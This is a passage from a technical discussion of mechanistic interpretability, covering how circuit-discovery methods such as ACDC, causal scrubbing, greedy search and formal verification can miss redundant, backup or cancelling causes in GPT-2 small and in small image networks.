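The scheme explains why a faithful circuit often omits a cause. To reproduce the model's output, a circuit needs every edge of each AND and ADDER gate but only one edge of each OR gate. A search that favors small circuits will therefore drop the other OR edges.

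Three common types of search each miss at least one edge of an OR gate. ACDC removes the first edge it tests because nothing changes, then has to keep the second, so which edge survives depends on the order of testing. Methods that train a mask also keep one edge, and which one depends on the mask's starting values. A gradient-based method that estimates each edge's effect with all the others in place finds neither.

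Chen, Yang and colleagues changed all three types of search to use both directions and tested them in GPT-2 small on name completion, grammatical agreement and a task about dates. The combined circuits were about as faithful as noising circuits with the same number of edges, but removing them from the model did more damage. The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. With 1,000 edges on the name-completion task, the number of edges that differed between two circuits fell by an average of about 22 for ACDC and 90 for the mask-based method. Some of the disagreement between circuits therefore comes from arbitrary choices among OR edges.

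The gates also matched what researchers already knew about the name-completion circuit. OR gates mostly received edges from heads of the same class, as when several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head, while AND gates mostly combined heads of different classes. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that the OR edges are backups or interchangeable.

Cutting a single edge can help to distinguish simultaneous causes from a dormant backup. In the small preemption network described at the beginning, h2 is off while h1 is on. If a researcher cuts only the edge from h1 to the output, h2 still receives h1's signal and stays off, so the output falls to 0. With two simultaneous causes, the output stays at 1 after such a cut. So if the rest of the model is intact and either of two edges can be cut alone without changing the output, that is better evidence of simultaneous causes than of a dormant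 backup.

The OR gates in GPT-2 may be the closest evidence so far to what Mueller lacked. Removing one of their edges had little effect, as expected. But an edge can also have little effect because it is unimportant. The classification also depends on how many edges each search keeps. If the denoising circuit is much larger than the noising circuit, ordinary ADDER edges appear to be OR edges. Chen, Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the two circuits the same size, which they treat as the best alignment.

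Their test of completeness is also weaker than the one Wang and colleagues introduced, because it removes only the whole circuit and never smaller groups within it. The three kinds of gate don't cover every case, since patching single edges doesn't find any of the inputs of a majority function.

### Causal scrubbing and causes that cancel

Researchers can also start from a finished hypothesis and try to break it. Heimersheim and Nanda call this confirmatory patching and cite causal scrubbing as a well-known example. The hypothesis states which components matter and what information each one carries. Causal scrubbing then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true:

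1. If a component supposedly doesn't matter, replace its activation with one from a randomly chosen input.
2. If a component supposedly carries only certain information, replace its activation with one from another input that agrees on that information.
3. Repeat this from the output back to the first layers, and measure the model's loss, which is its average error.

The usual score is the percentage of loss recovered:

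(scrubbed loss − random loss) / (original loss − random loss) × 100%.

The random loss is the original model's loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means that the replacements left the average loss unchanged, and 0% means that the scrubbed model's average loss equaled the random loss.

A hypothesis can score 100% and still omit causes if their effects cancel. Suppose the correct answer s is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest. Components A and B each contribute s, and C inhibits them by contributing −s, so the output is s + s − s = s. To test the hypothesis that A alone produces the output, causal scrubbing leaves A as it is and replaces B and C with values from other inputs, where the correct answers are s′ and s″. The loss is the squared difference between output and answer, and the random loss is 2.

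| Source of the replacements for B and C | Scrubbed output | Average loss | Loss recovered | Average of output × s |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The same other input | s + s′ − s′ = s | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Two different inputs | s + s′ − s″ | 2 | 0% | 1 |

The same false hypothesis gets either a perfect score or the worst one, depending on how the procedure draws the supposedly irrelevant inputs to a component. The standard procedure draws them all from a single example, which keeps their normal correlations, so it would give the hypothesis a perfect score.

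Comparing the scrubbed and original outputs on each input, instead of comparing the average loss, doesn't help because the outputs in the first row are identical. Drawing the replacements separately doesn't guarantee detection either, because the average margin in favour of the correct answer (last column) equals the original margin in both rows. A researcher who measured only that margin would again miss B and C.

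Simple ablation does better in this case. Setting B to zero in the full model reduces the output from s to 0, and setting C to zero raises it from s to 2s. These effects vanish only when B and C are replaced together.

Heimersheim and Nanda note that a circuit containing half the heads that support the right answer, and none of those that work against it, can appear to recover the model's full performance. A partial remedy is to compare the circuit's probabilities for every possible next word with the full model's, which penalises changes in either direction. However, this also requires the circuit to explain variation unrelated to the task, and it still misses causes that cancel out for every word.

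The replacement value can also hide a cause. Suppose a model normally relies on component M and switches to a backup when M's signal is absent. Setting M to zero activates the backup, so M appears not to matter. Giving M a value from another input leaves a normal-looking but wrong signal in place, so the backup stays off and the answer changes, which reveals M but not the backup. A large difference between the two results is a reason to look for a backup, although the zero could also cause that difference by putting the model in an abnormal state.

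### The cost of testing combinations

Testing groups of components directly would reveal the inputs of the majority function, but the number of groups grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. They form

144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs

and 487,344 groups of three. Testing all the pairs is practical for a model of this size, and testing all the threes may be. The number of subsets of every size is 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need more than 10²⁶ years.

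CoAx avoids most of this computation but must start from a known set of heads. Overlap-penalised search does not need one, but the subgraphs it finds may not be separate causes in the intact model.

Mueller considers greedy search a reasonable compromise. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a greedy search over edges. It starts at the output, patches each incoming edge to see whether it matters, and then repeats this for the components that the important edges come from. If the search tests heads instead of edges, one pass through GPT-2 small takes 144 tests. Repeating the passes until no single head can be removed takes at most 144 + 143 + … + 1 = 10,440 tests.

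The speed comes from never reconsidering a removal, which is why the search loses one input of OR. It can also get stuck with more components than it needs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a network that computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

for x between 0 and 1, using a separate component for each term. The last component gives the right output by itself, but removing any one of the three changes the output, so a greedy search keeps them all. As a search for the smallest circuit, this is a failure. For someone who wants a list of causes, however, keeping the two cancelling components is correct, since both act on the output.

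### Circuits with provable guarantees

Most circuit searches check faithfulness on a limited number of examples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan) instead proves that a circuit stays faithful throughout a continuous range of inputs. The method joins the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input. A verification program then bounds the difference between the two outputs, much as Strobel and colleagues used bounds to rule out many combinations at once. The greedy search removes a component only if the program can prove that the difference stays within a set tolerance.

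They used this method on four image networks. For comparison, they ran the same search with ordinary tests on samples, then checked whether the resulting circuits remained faithful when the images changed slightly.

| Task | Components | Sampled circuits that stayed faithful | Average time, sampled search | Average time, proven search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |
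| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |

The sampled circuits often failed after tiny changes to the image, so a good result on a few examples is weak evidence about nearby inputs. All the circuits from the proven search stayed faithful, and they were only slightly larger, averaging about 16 neurons instead of 13 for digits.

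The largest of these networks has half as many components as GPT-2 small has attention heads, and its components are much simpler. *FAME* (2026) provides similar guarantees for explanations made of pixels. It uses the same CIFAR-10 network and a digit classifier with two hidden layers of ten neurons. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs can't handle state-of-the-art models.

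A blocking set is a group of components whose removal prevents any circuit from being faithful. Hadad and colleagues also prove that the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set containing at least one member of every blocking set. Abductive and contrastive explanations are related in the same way. OR has one minimal blocking set, which contains both inputs, so either input alone is a smallest circuit. The blocking set includes the cause that this circuit omits.

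The search on the digit network was limited to blocking sets of up to three neurons, which left at most 31 + 465 + 4,495 = 4,991 groups to test instead of more than two billion subsets. The results gave a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit, and some circuits were exactly that size. A researcher could also use a list of blocking sets to find redundant causes, although that was not the aim of the search.

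The proof requires that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, but opposing components can violate this condition. In the example of A, B and C, the circuit containing only A is faithful as long as B and C take their values from the same input. Adding B makes the circuit unfaithful, because B's original value no longer cancels C's replaced value. Hadad and colleagues ensure that the condition holds by assuming, among other things, that any combination of activations from different inputs could also occur on a single input. B and C violate this assumption because their values are always opposite on a single input.

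Even where the proof applies, it certifies that a circuit is faithful and has no unnecessary parts, not that it includes every cause.

### When to stop looking

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the evidence for a circuit as strong if patching the circuit restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and the results hold on new examples. It also warns that several circuits may implement the same behaviour. Researchers must therefore test the components that an explanation leaves out before they end the search.

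The researcher first chooses the components, the prompts, the replacement values and a continuous measure of the output. The researcher also sets the smallest effect that counts, ε, and the largest group that is practical to test, k. The search can stop when all of these conditions hold:

1. The cited components alone reproduce the output to within ε.
2. Removing all the cited components returns the output to within ε of the baseline.
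3. Supplying any uncited component alone to the baseline run changes the output by less than ε.
4. In any group of up to k components, removing the whole group has the same effect, to within ε, as removing only its cited members.
5. The first four conditions also hold on new prompts and with a different kind of replacement value.

An explanation of GPT-2's answer that cites only the name movers fails the second condition, because most of the logit difference remains after removing them. The explanation that cites only A fails the fourth condition with k = 1, because removing B changes the output. An explanation that cites two of three yes votes passes with k = 1 but fails with k = 2, because removing one cited vote doesn't change the result, but removing both it and the uncited vote reverses it.

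With k = 2, the fourth condition requires 10,440 removals in GPT-2 small for each set of prompts. An explanation that passes may still omit causes that these tests can't detect. The tests can't detect a component that has the same value in every run, or anything missing from the list of candidates, such as the computations hidden in an attribution graph's error nodes. They also don't distinguish a dormant backup from an active cause. A different choice of components might lead to a different answer, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that nobody yet knows whether circuits made of features are as non-unique as circuits made of heads and MLPs.

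These tests can also miss redundancy spread over more than k components. In the vote with 21 yes votes, an explanation that cites any 11 of them is sufficient, and removing those 11 reverses the result. The explanation satisfies the first four conditions for every k up to 10, although it omits ten votes that have the same role as the ones it cites. A researcher would have to remove votes in groups of 11 to discover the omitted ones. In GPT-2 small, the 144 attention heads form about nine quadrillion groups of that size.
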